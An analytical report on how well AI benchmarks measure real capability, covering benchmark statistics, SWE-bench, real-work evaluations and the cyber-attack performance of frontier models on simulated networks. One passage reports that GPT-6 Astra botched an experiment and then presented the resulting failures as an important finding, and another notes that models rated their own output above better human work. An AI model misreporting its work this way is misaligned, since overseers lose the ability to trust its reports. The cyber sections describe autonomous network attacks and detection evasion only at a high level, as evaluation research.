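Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The other two thirds gave readers little help in judging how the tested skill relates to real work.

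The review covers only conference papers, so it misses many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. The review's percentages are therefore rough, but these disagreements are too small to explain the shortage of random samples and statistical tests.

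### Scores that rise together

The best argument for treating a benchmark score as a measure of general capability is that it can predict other results, even when the benchmark is vaguely defined and its tasks were chosen for convenience. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a few weighted sums of the scores in a large table can reproduce most of the table, and Ho and colleagues could predict most results from one number per model. If results on untested tasks follow the same pattern, a handful of benchmarks is enough to show how capable a model is compared with others.

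Scores on different tasks are likely to rise together, because most tasks require a model to read instructions, recall facts and keep track of a long argument. Training a larger model on more data tends to improve all of these abilities at once.

Correlated benchmark scores are weaker evidence of particular skills than of general capability. Psychologists expect tests of the same skill to correlate strongly (convergent validity) and tests of different skills to correlate less (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. If a reasoning test correlates as strongly with a test of general knowledge as with other reasoning tests, its scores may reflect overall ability, but the correlations don't show that it measures reasoning in particular.

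Much of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus an independent deviation with a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across several years of models, the correlation between the tests is 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. If the standard deviation of general ability is only 2 points among the leading models of a single month, the correlation falls to 4 / (4 + 9), or 0.31. The tests can then easily separate a 2026 model from a 2023 one but are of little use for predicting which of today's best models will do better at a given job.

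Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 scored higher, with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164.

### Why a correlation doesn't fix the level

Even if scores on a job correlate perfectly with a benchmark, the correlation doesn't show how well a model does that job. In the following example, scores on two jobs each correlate perfectly with the benchmark.

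| Model | Benchmark | Job X | Job Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 2% |
| B | 75% | 65% | 5% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 8% |

Someone who knows only the benchmark scores and the correlation can predict that C is the best of the three at either job, but not whether C succeeds 80% of the time or 8%. Somebody has to test at least two of the models on the job itself to find that out.

A correlation found in earlier models may also not hold for a new one. Suppose the developer of model D trains it heavily on tasks like those in the benchmark, and it scores 95% there but only 50% on job X, rather than the 85% expected from the results of A, B and C. Such training needn't involve cheating, since a company that sells a coding assistant will naturally train it on coding problems.

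A possible case is ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, the model scored 100% on the original set but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. As with DeepSeek R1's lower score on newer contest problems, the cause could be contamination or harder tasks. Either way, using the original score to predict performance on newly found flaws would have given an estimate 61 points too high.

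### Small repairs and a programmer's job

Brand and Denain argue that SWE-bench Verified, which companies often cite as a measure of software engineering, mainly tests small, clearly described repairs. Its builders kept only code changes that a project had accepted and that came with new tests, which favours isolated bugs. Human reviewers then removed tasks with vague descriptions, although vague requests are a normal part of a programmer's work.

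An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classifies 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganising existing code. Fixes that the reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes changed five lines of code on average. Half of the problem reports date from 2020 or earlier.

The time estimates may understate how hard the tasks are. METR had engineers fix four of the bugs estimated to take under 15 minutes, and the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, and Brand and Denain note that nobody reported how well the engineers knew the projects.

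In 2025, Brand and Denain wrote that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can make small to medium repairs in Python projects on their own. The best models have since passed 96%. Contamination weakens that evidence somewhat, as does METR's finding that project maintainers would reject many solutions that pass the tests. Still, such scores would be hard to explain if models couldn't do much of this work.

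The scores don't measure how well a model does the rest of a programmer's job. Suppose repairs of this kind make up 20% of the job and a model gets 97% of them right. By the weighted-average formula for omitted tasks, its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, depending on how it does on the other 80%.

### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

To narrow such a range, someone has to test models on the rest of the job. Epoch AI did this with its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against the same list of requirements they would apply to a colleague.

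The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of their submissions if an employee had handed it in. The requirements they missed may also be the harder ones, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgement.

One of GPT-6 Astra's errors came in a small experiment it was asked to run on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

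*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

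Fable's strength in software probably doesn't explain the gap, because the previous versions of the two models tied at 65% on Epoch's work even though Fable was already ahead on software benchmarks.

A gap between two models could also be due to chance, because such studies cover few kinds of work. Hong and colleagues, for example, reported results for five categories in October. If the difference in scores varies across five categories with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference has a standard error of 9 points. An average gap of 17 points would then suggest, but not establish, that one model is better at work in general.

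The other model does better on a different selection of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall despite poor results in software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose the fields where they expect leading models to matter most, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. Realistic tasks make a score a better measure of useful work, but the score still depends on which work the evaluators choose to include.

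### Evidence on Mythos Preview from outside the benchmarks

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. It considered finding unknown software flaws separately from writing exploits for known ones.

There was clear evidence that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of the trend on exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

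Some of the index's sources have the selection problems described in earlier sections. OpenAI, for example, runs only 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, which tests models on web applications with known flaws. Some scores count a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of 8 or 16 attempts succeeds. Combining many benchmarks makes the result depend less on any one of these choices. But it can't make up for the lack of a good measure of a particular skill, and Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still left models room to improve.

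It therefore looked at what happened when companies used the model. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Running an older model on the same code with the same budget would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money.

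Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, and other AI tools had already searched it, so this result is no more typical than a success on a deliberately weak system. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice, and that its advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

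Security professionals also doubted that test results would carry over to real attacks. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the alarm went beyond the evidence, according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that early users still had to direct the models and check their results. Both articles date from May 2026, and the case that the models need a human has since weakened.

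### Simulated company networks

The UK's AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that are closer to real attack conditions than single exercises are. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved to them because capture-the-flag exercises were too simple and gave a poor picture of defensive monitoring.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

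The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The ExploitGym results give some reason to doubt that it would, since Mythos Preview repeated only 45 of its 157 successes with the software's standard defences on.

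Zero Energy, the hardest range so far from the AI Security Institute (AISI), removes some of these limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range with the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

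Twelve successes in 12 runs give a Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, but that interval applies only to the model's success rate on Zero Energy. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they amount to little more than one observation for estimating what share of companies the model could break into.

The test also differed from a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures suggest that the error alone didn't make the network easy to hack. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as in the main ExploitGym tests.

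The lack of a security team matters because avoiding detection is a separate skill that hasn't improved along with the others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of tasks.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

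If all hacking skills rose together, the last row would show a clear improvement. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result because a network can follow many good security practices and still have weaknesses.

Good defenders reduce the danger less than they might seem to, because the attacks are cheap. Suppose security teams stop 90% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, and an attacker doesn't care which company they breach. Attacking ten similar companies at $168 each would cost $1,680 and have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, if the outcomes are independent.

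### Selection that hides ability

The choice of tasks, settings and model version can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview came from an early version. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the early version. That increase is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. But the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

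The early version failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through to reach the industrial equipment. AISI therefore warned against concluding from this failure that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Tasks that no one can solve have a similar effect. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI they think 60% to 70% of the software flaws in its tasks can be exploited with the defences off. If the figure is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with its official score of 17.5%.

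Epoch AI's test of its own work also leaves out a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had counted as a sixth category with a score near 100%, Fable 5.1's average would have been about 71% instead of 65%. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps a test challenging, but it also means models will always seem unable to do the work that remains.

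A token limit can also make a score understate a model's ability. AISI stopped each run on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. AISI published a graph of steps completed against tokens used, which shows that the model's average of 22 steps is a lower limit on what it could do with more tokens.
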